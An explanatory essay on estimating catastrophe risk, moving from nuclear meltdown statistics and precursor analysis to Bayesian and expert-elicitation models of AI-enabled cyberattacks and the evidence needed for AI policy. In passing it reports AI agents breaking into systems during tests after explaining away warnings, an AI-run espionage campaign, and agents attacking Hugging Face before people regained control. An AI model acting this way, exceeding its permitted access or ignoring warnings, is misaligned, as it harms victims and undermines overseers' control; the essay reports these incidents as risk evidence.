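The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry account, counts two "major" accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima. It leaves out Three Mile Island because the radiation stayed inside. Raju counts every commercial reactor in which a significant amount of fuel melted, which adds Three Mile Island, one East German reactor and two French ones, and counts the three Fukushima reactors separately. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) includes more partial meltdowns but treats Fukushima as one accident, as does Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety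 of nuclear reactors?*.

| Source of the count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association | 2 | over 20,000 | over 10,000 |
| Raju, Fukushima counted once | 6 | 15,247 | 2,541 |
| Raju, Fukushima counted three times | 8 | 15,247 | 1,906 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | 19,000 | 1,900 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10 | 14,500 | 1,450 |

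At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of core melts in 15,247 reactor-years is 0.76, and the chance of six or more is about 1 in 7,000. The industry's count is the wrong one to test this rate with, because the study's figure was for core melts whether or not radiation escaped. That count fits the rate much better, since the expected number in 20,000 reactor-years is one and the chance of two or more is about one in four.

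The worldwide count isn't quite a fair test of the study's figure either, because the study covered only American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a very different design. Raju's list includes one American core melt, Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the expected number over that period is 0.25, with a 22% chance of at least one. At Raju's rate of 1 in 1,906 reactor-years, the expected number is 2.6, with a 26% chance of no more than one. The American record therefore fits both rates about equally well, although they differ by a factor of ten.

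People have also disagreed about which operating experience belongs in the denominator. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the official number of the study it examines, compared the study's predicted chance of a core melt with the record of American and foreign water-cooled reactors, then added US Navy reactors. It concluded that the study had not underestimated that chance. Adding naval reactors lengthens the clean record, but this is useful only if a submarine's reactor is about as likely to melt as a power station's.

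Even meltdowns can go unnoticed for a time. For months after the accident at Three Mile Island, people assumed that the core had not melted, although about half of it had. Raju was surprised to find that the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps no comprehensive list of core-damage accidents.

### Has the rate fallen?

A simple count assumes reactors were equally dangerous in 1969 and 2011. Most of the meltdowns came early, when there were few reactors, so the rate has probably fallen. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted two models to the same ten accidents. With a constant rate, the estimate for 2011 is one accident per 1,500 reactor-years. If the rate can change steadily over time, the estimate falls by about 11% a year and reaches one per 31,000 reactor-years by 2011, about twenty times lower than the constant-rate estimate.

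The choice of model also determines how much Fukushima should change the estimate. The disaster raises the estimate by 8% if the model assumes a constant rate, and more than triples it if the model assumes the rate has been falling. In the model that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer, which gives recent years more weight, it raises the estimate tenfold.

The falling trend describes the history better than a constant rate does, but it may exaggerate the improvement. Even with Fukushima included in the data, it implies only about a 1.4% chance of a meltdown among the world's 433 reactors in 2011, the year Fukushima happened.

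In 2011, a French engineer and an economist made the opposite error and overestimated the risk of a reactor accident in Europe. They divided four destroyed reactors by 14,000 reactor-years, multiplied by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years, got 1.2, and concluded that an accident was certain. But 1.2 is the expected number of accidents, not a probability. Even assuming that constant rate, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70%.

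Calculated rates for newer reactors are far lower than any of these. Raju cites 1 in 2 million per reactor-year for Westinghouse's AP1000 and 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam in India. Using a simple model, Raju finds that the record of accidents rules out the second figure with more than 99.9999% confidence, and says this holds even if safety has improved exponentially.

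The accidents happened in older plants, so they don't directly test a new design. But for the Kudankulam reactors' estimated accident rate to be correct, they would have to be about 5,000 times as safe as the historical average. Nobody can confirm this from experience, because by the rule of three it would take 30 million reactor-years without an accident, or about 70,000 years with the present number of reactors.

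### Using near misses

A serious accident usually requires several failures, so regulators can also learn from events in which only some of them occurred. NRC set up a programme for this in 1979. It looks for *precursors*, events that left a reactor with at least a 1 in a million chance of core damage. Analysts take the failures that happened as given and use event trees to estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed as well. They can then estimate the accident rate by adding up these chances and dividing by the reactor-years:

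accident rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/T

A few close calls can account for most of the sum of the probabilities. Suppose a record has 160 events that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a meltdown, and three that each had a 1 in 10 chance. The three contribute 0.3 of the total of 0.316, or 95%.

*Precursors to potential severe core-damage accidents* identified 169 precursors among about 19,400 event reports for 1969 to 1979. According to NRC, the resulting estimate was 1.7 to 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or 34 to 90 times the 1975 figure. The estimate included Three Mile Island, a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California, and a cable fire. An NRC memo (1983) describes the result as controversial because it was so high, and the industry assembled its own team to review it.

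The estimate was also three to nine times the rate Raju later found worldwide. It may have been too high, since it depended on the analysts' judgment of how close each event had come to a serious accident. But regulators and operators changed the plants after Three Mile Island, so even a correct estimate for the 1970s should be too high for later decades.

More recent near misses have been less serious. The NRC counted 149 precursors in a later decade, but the last one with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage occurred in 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, found 165 event reports for 2024, of which 24 needed analysis. In the 1970s there were well over a thousand reports a year. Safer plants could explain the drop in reports, but so could narrower reporting rules.

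The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are near misses of the same sort, but nobody can yet put them into this formula. That would require an event tree showing what else would have had to fail before thousands of people were harmed, with a probability at each branch. Jackson and colleagues point out that the method assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, but an AI system can fail in ways that hide the error. Wisakanto and colleagues add that engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a power grid. These researchers recommend estimating likelihood and severity only to the nearest order of magnitude or so, and writing down every assumption.

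Even without a formula, near misses can reveal a path that nobody had put in the tree, which a clean record can't do.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

If a report puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion, the report is more likely to contain a serious mistake than the disaster is to happen. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, built an argument on this. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the report's argument is sound. Then

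P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(¬A) × P(X | ¬A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a 1 in a million chance of disaster, which makes the total about 1,000 times the report's figure. Making the original calculation more precise would barely change that total.

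A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received the scrutiny that leading ones do. They also describe a safety analysis of about 30 steps for an American particle collider. The analysis put the risk of disaster below 2 in a billion a year, but an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance that it contained at least one error.

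A model can also get the physics wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

Ord and colleagues argue that nearly any correction for a flawed argument raises an estimate of 1 in a billion, because there is almost no room below it, even though the flaw could just as well have overstated the danger. The correction matters only for extreme probabilities and makes almost no difference to an estimate of 10%. Most published estimates of AI risk are far above 1 in a billion, so their argument is mainly a warning about future claims that a system is almost perfectly safe.

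The weak point is P(X | ¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is very hard to estimate. The 1 in 1,000 in the example is only an illustration. We have nothing to base a value on for particle colliders, but the accident record gives a rough one for reactors. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that Westinghouse's analysis is seriously flawed, and that the true rate in that case is Raju's 1 in 1,906. The estimate for the AP1000 then rises from 1 in 2 million to about 1 in 170,000, which would still make it much safer than the average reactor of the past.

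Independent arguments can reduce the problem. A 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate at once. If they did not, the study argued, they would probably keep their electric charge and so be no more dangerous than those made by cosmic rays. It also argued that black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed certain dense stars. There would be danger only if all three arguments failed. Ord and colleagues also recommend checking whether a model correctly predicts smaller accidents, since those happen often enough to count.

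### What survivors can't have seen

Physicists often defend colliders by pointing out that cosmic rays strike planets and stars at even higher energies without destroying them. Ord and colleagues describe a gap that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found in this argument in 2005. If such collisions sometimes destroyed planets, anyone able to examine the record would still be on a planet that had survived, so Earth's clean record would look the same whether the universe was safe or we had been very lucky. The same problem arises with any hazard that could cause extinction, because a species that can examine its records has survived.

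Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by using the date when the Earth formed. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this they estimated the risk from colliders at less than 1 in a trillion a year. By then the American collider had been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument.

The main objection to the survivorship claim is that survival can be evidence even if nobody could have observed the alternative. If twelve good marksmen shoot at a prisoner and all miss, the prisoner can reasonably conclude that they missed on purpose, even though a dead prisoner couldn't have observed anything. Similarly, if humanity was certain to survive in a safe world but had a 10% chance in a dangerous one, survival was ten times as likely in the safe world, which seems a good reason to think that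 the world is safe.

Defenders of the claim reply that we should compare only worlds where someone is alive to ask the question, and all of those worlds have a clean record. The disagreement is about whether people should treat their own existence as something that might not have happened, and philosophers haven't settled it.

Even if the claim is right, it shows only that past survival isn't evidence against a high risk of extinction, not that the risk is high. It applies only to events that would leave no observers, so it gives no reason to distrust the record of meltdowns or epidemics. The dispute makes little practical difference for AI so far, because a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence even when taken at face value.

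## How can model estimates and observed data be combined?

One way to combine a forecast with a record of incidents is to start from the forecast and update it using the record. Bayes' rule determines the size of the update, which depends on how uncertain the forecast was and how complete the record is. The record of AI catastrophes is nearly empty, so researchers have begun to build estimates from smaller parts, some of which have data. They can't yet show that these estimates are right, because nobody has tested the models against real losses.

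### Updating a rate

Suppose a forecaster expects a certain kind of AI incident about twice a year, but is very unsure of that rate. A gamma distribution is a convenient way to express this estimate. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/*b*, and it treats the forecaster as if they had already seen *a* events in *b* years. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the mean is 2 a year and the 90% range runs from about 0.1 to 6.

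Now suppose a database records *k* events over an exposure *E*, and each event has a detection probability *p*. If events occur independently at a rate λ, the database should contain λpE of them on average. Bayes' rule multiplies the forecaster's distribution by the probability of the record. Leaving out constants, this gives

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) × λ^k e^(−pEλ) = λ^(a+k−1) e^(−(b+pE)λ)

The result is another gamma distribution, with a mean of

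(a + k)/(b + pE)

A model estimate can be expressed as a number of imaginary events over an imaginary amount of exposure. The analyst then adds the real events to the imaginary events, and the real exposure to the imaginary exposure, counting only the share of real exposure in which an event could have left a record.

If two years then pass without a recorded incident, the estimate falls from 2 a year to 1/(0.5 + 2), or 0.4, provided people record every incident. If they record only one in ten, it falls only to 1/(0.5 + 0.2), or 1.43. A forecaster with ten times as much imaginary experience (*a* = 10 and *b* = 5) would also end up at 1.43, even with a complete record. So an estimate may barely change after a period with no recorded incidents, either because the record is incomplete or because the forecaster gave the initial estimate a lot of weight, and you can't tell which from the final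 number.

The detection probability is usually unknown too. Suppose the forecaster thinks it equally likely that people record every incident or only one in ten. Two years with no recorded incidents had a 20% chance if people record everything and a 71% chance if they record one in ten, so the blank record is evidence that people are missing incidents. The correct estimate therefore gives more weight to 1.43 than to 0.4, and is 1.2 rather than their simple average of 0.91.

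### Borrowing a record from elsewhere

A new product has no record of its own, so its developer may want to use incidents from a similar one. The formula can allow for this by giving the borrowed events and the borrowed exposure a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

(a + wk)/(b + wpE)

Suppose a bank wants to know how often its new chatbot will promise customers something the bank doesn't offer. Airlines' chatbots have made false promises like this 12 times in 2 million conversations, and the airlines recorded every case. The bank starts with the same *a* and *b* as before, but measures exposure in millions of conversations.

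| Weight on the airlines' record | Estimated false promises per million conversations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 5.2 |

The weight *w* that the bank should give the airlines' record depends on whether the same causes are at work at the bank, so it can't be determined from that record alone. If the bank uses the same underlying model with similar instructions, a high weight is reasonable. If its chatbot can only quote from approved text, the weight should be close to zero, even though an incident database would probably file both products together as customer-service chatbots. The dispute over whether to include submarine reactors in the safety record of power stations was also about what *w* should be.

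It often makes more sense to reuse part of the evidence from an incident than all of it. For example, the break-ins during Anthropic's tests were caused by a configuration error and the models' tendency to explain away warnings. For a hospital that wants to install the same model, the frequency of the error is of little use, but the tendency is much more relevant because it would come with the model. The hospital would still need its own estimates of how often the model would encounter such a situation and how much damage it could do there.

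Knowledge that a path to harm exists transfers from one setting to another more easily than a rate does. Records without incidents transfer less well. A thousand incident-free deployments in which the AI could only draft text are hardly evidence about one in which it can move money. If one flaw in a widely used model causes incidents at ten companies, all ten count towards the harm, but they are closer to one event than to ten when estimating how often such flaws arise.

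Old incidents may also be a poor guide to new systems. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses test scores to estimate AI's effect, partly for this reason and partly because too few incident reports involve AI.

### Building an estimate from parts

The method has six steps. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The easiest example to follow is a ransomware attack on a small firm, in which criminals steal the firm's files, lock the originals and demand payment.

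The team first chose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method can easily give more than 500 possibilities. The team preferred attacks that had been common in the past and dropped those that seemed unrealistic, nearly duplicated another or left little for AI to improve. They acknowledge that this approach favours familiar attacks over entirely new ones.

Next they broke each scenario into factors:

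expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

They broke the chance of success down further into the steps of an attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A ransomware gang has to get into the network, run its software, gain wider privileges, and so on. The attack fails if any necessary step fails, so the team estimated the chance of each step assuming the previous one had succeeded, then multiplied these chances. This is close to the event trees that nuclear engineers use.

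The third step was a baseline for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. The team took it from security companies' reports, police cases and surveys. For ransomware against small firms it came to

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Two checks on the baseline gave encouraging results. The researchers gave one expert reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. They also scaled their ransom figure up to the whole ransomware business and got about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, had counted $813 million for 2024. The scaling assumes that everyone in the business earns about the same, so the agreement is partly luck, but the comparison would probably have revealed a tenfold error.

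In the fourth step, they linked the factors to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. They used Cybench, which has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. Some of the links are weak. For example, they linked the size of the ransom to Cybench because some of its tasks involve encryption, although they acknowledge that ransoms are probably not closely related to either benchmark. A benchmark also stops being informative once AI systems can solve nearly all of it, and Cybench was approaching that point by the end of 2025.

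In the fifth step, the team asked experts how much AI would change each factor. Nine cybersecurity specialists answered questions such as how many gangs there would be if a given task were the hardest the AI could solve. For each answer, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed and revised their answers. The ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each person, so the team used the specialists only for that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, it asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five invented experts.

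Some of the specialists' answers had obvious faults. One specialist gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same figure for every level of AI ability. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the specialists' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower.

The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values together. The table shows the results of 100,000 runs for ransomware against small firms, using the invented experts.

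| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely yearly loss | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Systems that can solve both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million figure is not comparable with the baseline of $102 million, so the small gap between them does not show that the AI of 2025 made no difference. The baseline is a product of best guesses, and with lopsided ranges the product of the most likely values is not the most likely product. For example, multiplying the most likely values for October 2025 gives about $30 million in recovery costs, while the simulation's most likely figure is $77 million. When the study compares averages calculated in the same way, AI raises the expected loss in this scenario and in six of the other eight.

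In the remaining two, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, the best AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the loss. The invented experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. That alone lowers the average, so some of the apparent reduction is probably an artefact.

The human specialists expected much larger increases than the invented specialists did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call all these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. That is sensible, since the upper end of the first range is about 200 times the lower end. The ranges also cover only uncertainty about the average loss, so they may leave out most of the danger from a rare, enormous attack.

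Observed attacks enter this model only through the baseline. After that, the estimate changes with benchmark scores, regardless of how many attacks occur. Later observations would be easy to include. The baseline implies 128 successful attacks a year. If a forecaster gives that figure the same weight as four observed attacks (*a* = 4 and *b* = 1/32), and insurers then record 40 attacks in a year, the new estimate depends on the share of attacks that insurers hear about. It rises to 190 if they hear about one in five, and falls to 83 if they hear about half. Someone would therefore have to estimate that share before using the formula.

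### A network of causes

AI companies have promised extra safeguards once their models pass certain thresholds, but they often define those thresholds with words like "meaningful" or "significant". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a *Bayesian network* to calculate the probability that AI has raised a risk above a stated threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for each combination of values its causes can take.

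In a small example network with invented numbers, losses from phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) depend on whether AI can write messages as well as an expert fraudster and whether email filters are strong. The table gives the chance that losses exceed the threshold.

| | Weak filters | Strong filters |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes as well as an expert | 60% | 20% |
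| AI does not | 10% | 2% |

Before any tests, an analyst gives the AI a 30% chance of writing that well and the filters a 50% chance of being strong. The chance of passing the threshold is then 16%. If an evaluation shows that the AI can write that well, the chance rises to 40%. If the filters also turn out to be strong, it drops to 20%.

The same calculation can also estimate the AI's capability from observed losses. If losses pass the threshold, the probability that the AI writes as well as an expert rises from 30% to 74%, even if nobody has tested its writing. Incidents and evaluations can therefore both update the same estimate, a feature the ransomware model lacks.

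The paper also uses phishing as its main example and reviews evidence that could fill in such nodes. In one trial, a largely automated AI system got 54% of recipients to click on a link, about the same as human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing messages. An industry group counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as five years earlier. The trial and the count are evidence about different nodes, because the trial concerns what AI can do, while the count would also rise if criminals sent more messages without AI.

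Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as a hypothetical sample whose size depends on the expert's confidence. Real data can then outweigh the opinion as they accumulate. The imaginary events in the gamma distribution work the same way, and both methods give too much weight to an overconfident expert.

The ransomware model is technically also a Bayesian network, so the two approaches differ mainly in what they include. Murray and colleagues follow particular attacks in detail and estimate a loss in dollars, but they assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't adapt. Jackson and colleagues want to model the wider system, including defences, and estimate a probability. The wider network needs far more probabilities as inputs. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one with ten causes needs 1,024.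 An ordinary Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't easily represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

### Obstacles to checking the models

Members of both teams helped write the September 2026 account of the workshop with 22 experts. In it, Jackson and colleagues describe validation as one of the least developed parts of the field. Validation is difficult because the catastrophes these models are meant to anticipate haven't happened, but using the smaller harms that have happened also presents problems.

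Estimates of the damage from attacks differ between sources. The cyber study lists two figures for the average ransom payment, CrowdStrike's $2.73 million for 2024 and Coveware's estimate of about $550,000 for early 2025. The companies probably see different victims, but a modeller has to choose one figure or invent a compromise. Estimates from a single source can also change sharply. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average cost of recovering from an attack fell from $2.83 million in 2024 to $1.53 million in 2025. Nobody could have detected a 20% increase caused by AI over that year from those figures.

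Modellers also usually assume their parameters are independent, although AI abilities tend to improve together. A system that gets better at writing malicious software will probably get better at avoiding detection too. Suppose each of the four factors in the ransomware formula will either stay the same or triple, with equal probability. The expected loss is 16 times today's if the factors vary independently, but 41 times today's if they move together, because there is then an even chance that all four triple.

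Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by using one expert's estimates throughout each run and by tying all the factors to the AI's test results. They don't account for the likelihood that more gangs would join in if attacks succeeded more often. But modelling every such link would require someone to estimate the strength of each one from almost no data, and the number of pairs rises from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten.

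The baseline without AI is also disappearing. If yearly losses rise from $100 million to $150 million, AI is responsible for the extra $50 million only if losses would otherwise have stayed the same. As more criminals use AI in ways that investigators can't see, fewer attacks without AI will be left for comparison. The remaining option is to recruit people, give AI to half of them and compare the results. Such trials can measure how AI changes one person's success, but not how many people decide to become criminals.

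### Backtesting

In a fair backtest, a researcher gives a risk model only the information available at some past date and compares its predictions with what happened next. Insurers can do this for floods because they have long records. If the model gives ranges, the researcher also checks how often outcomes fall inside them, which should be about nine times in ten for 90% ranges.

No AI risk model appears to have passed such a test. The workshop account states that AI risk modelling lacks this kind of validation, and Murray and colleagues leave comparison with real outcomes to future work. The models are also very new, so there has been little time to check their predictions.

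A backtest of the cyber study would initially provide little evidence of its accuracy, because its nine scenarios would give only nine comparisons a year. If the scenarios were independent, a model with correct 90% ranges would capture all nine outcomes 39% of the time, and a model whose ranges captured only 80% of outcomes would still capture all nine 13% of the time. A range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion is also so wide that the outcome could easily fall inside it even if the model were poor. The invented experts could also bias the test, because a language model trained on text from after the chosen date may have the outcomes in its training data.

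Researchers can still test parts of a model. For example, the randomised trial of 2025 would have been hard to reconcile with a model of biological risk that assumed AI made novices five times as successful in the laboratory. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before similar trials in cybersecurity, so that they can't adjust the predictions afterwards.

Some predictions can also be checked against real attacks. One of the ransomware models predicts that each gang will attempt substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and companies that monitor attacks should be able to see an increase of that size. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving a network the information available before a known attack to see whether the network would have predicted the attack. One possible test case is the AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic announced in November 2025. The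 test would be weak unless it also included periods without such an attack, since a network that always predicts an attack would pass.

Modellers can change one input at a time to see which ones matter, or compare several models with different structures. The workshop's participants thought that models could be useful even if their estimates of the size of a loss differed, provided they ranked the possible safeguards in the same order. A shared ranking is reassuring only if the models are reasonably independent. Two models that use the same experts, benchmarks and ransomware surveys could easily produce the same ranking and both be wrong.

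## How strong must the evidence be before governments act?

Nobody has tested AI risk models against real losses, but governments still have to decide what to do. How much evidence they need depends largely on what a measure costs. Making companies test their AI systems and report the results is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if a catastrophe is very unlikely. Stopping AI development would cost far more, so it needs much stronger evidence.

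### Can a guess justify a law?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Governments that restrict people based on a forecast must therefore be able to justify its probability estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to do this and argue that none works for human extinction caused by AI.

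Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Choosing the class always takes judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Extinction by AI has no close precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual substitutes, such as the extinction of animals, because these provide no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

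Forecasters can also calculate a risk from a theory. Astronomers can extrapolate from records of thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI, where the main unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it.

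That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said practically zero. Few participants changed their minds, despite spending months trying to persuade one another.

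Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good forecasting record on other questions doesn't make someone's estimates of AI risk more credible, because scoring rules barely penalise people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from the scores who was better. They conclude that such exaggeration is undetectable, but checking the low forecasts separately can reveal it. If someone gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high. It would still be unclear whether skill at judging other rare events carries over to AI.

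They also suspect that the estimates are inflated, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

### Building a reference class anyway

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff accepts that superhuman AI is unprecedented but tries to find reference classes for it. Each class gives a range of estimates for the chance of extinction or a possibly comparable failure.

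| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable species arrived | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

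Depending on how one combines them, the chance of extinction by 2070 comes out anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

The first row relies on the same kind of evidence as the ecologists' dispute. This evidence includes large animals that disappeared soon after humans arrived, island birds that invasive mammals wiped out, and projections of how many mammals will eventually go extinct. Some of the uncertainty about future extinctions therefore also affects the row's estimate for AI. Freitas-Groff notes that the more weight people give to this comparison, the more they should worry about AI.

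The estimated risk that the next invention will cause human extinction depends on how one counts inventions. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff starts from an assumption equivalent to half an extinction in one imaginary trial. After *n* inventions without an extinction, the estimate is 0.5/(*n* + 1), which gives 0.61% for 81 inventions and about 6% for seven. Grouping the same inventions into a few broad categories can therefore raise the estimate tenfold.

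Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and a range this wide could support almost any policy. But the exercise meets part of Narayanan and Kapoor's demand, because anyone can see which comparison produces a high or low figure and argue about that comparison.

A better reply is that doing nothing also relies on an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader answered that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable rule about who must justify a restriction, but it doesn't reduce the risk or give a reason to oppose measures that restrict hardly anyone.

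### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects accumulates slowly. A government that acts early may entrench useless or harmful rules, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, recommends no particular policy.

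Governments that wait for stronger evidence may not get it. Some problems appear only when people use a system. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, though their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Companies also keep much of what they know private. Outsiders can't easily repeat their work because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

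The evidence can also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues reviewed research published before December 2025 and judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently. Five months after the review came out, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. People regained control, so the attack doesn't refute that judgment, but it shows how soon a serious incident can follow a fairly reassuring review.

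Some companies have already acted without proof that their models were dangerous. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

### When demands for evidence serve delay

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments make major policy commitments. They wanted more research on *marginal risk*, the amount AI adds to dangers that exist without it.

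Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that industries have often used demands for strong evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose.

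Neither the history nor the company ties show that the 2024 argument is wrong. The evidence against smoking was already strong by 1965, and there is no comparable evidence for extinction by AI. Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that a lack of evidence counts against some laws and in favour of others. *Substantive* regulation, such as a ban on a food ingredient, limits what companies may do, while *process* regulation, such as a rule that food must carry a nutrition label, governs how they do it. Not knowing whether a model is dangerous is a reason to hesitate before banning it, but also to require its developer to find out.

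They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, though they did not say what part regulators should play.

Casper and colleagues also quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on the ozone layer. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. A government that had insisted on seeing recorded damage first might have waited much longer for that evidence.

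More paperwork doesn't necessarily give regulators better evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines the evidence people submit to American agencies, describes the danger of information capture, in which regulated companies can gain control over decisions by supplying more technical material than officials can assess. Process rules therefore need officials or independent experts who can check what companies submit.

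### The costs of a false alarm and a missed warning

How much evidence a measure needs depends on its cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion. Mandatory testing costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of the catastrophe by a fifth, while a long pause in AI development costs $200 billion and cuts the chance by four fifths.

If no catastrophe was coming, the government has wasted the cost of the measure on a false alarm. If one was coming and the government did nothing, it has missed a warning, and the average loss it could have averted is $4 trillion with testing or $16 trillion with the pause. A measure is worth its cost if

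probability of catastrophe × average loss averted > cost of the measure

Testing therefore needs a probability above 2/4,000, or 0.05%, and the pause needs one above 200/16,000, or 1.25%. The table uses the lowest of Freitas-Groff's combined estimates and the two tournament medians as the probabilities. (Those were estimates for extinction, which would cost far more than $20 trillion.)

| Probability of catastrophe | Net benefit of testing | Net benefit of a pause | Best choice |
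|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −$1.6 billion | −$198 billion | Neither |
| 0.38% | $13 billion | −$139 billion | Testing |
| 3% | $118 billion | $280 billion | Pause |

The experts and superforecasters would disagree about the pause, but both of their estimates justify at least testing.

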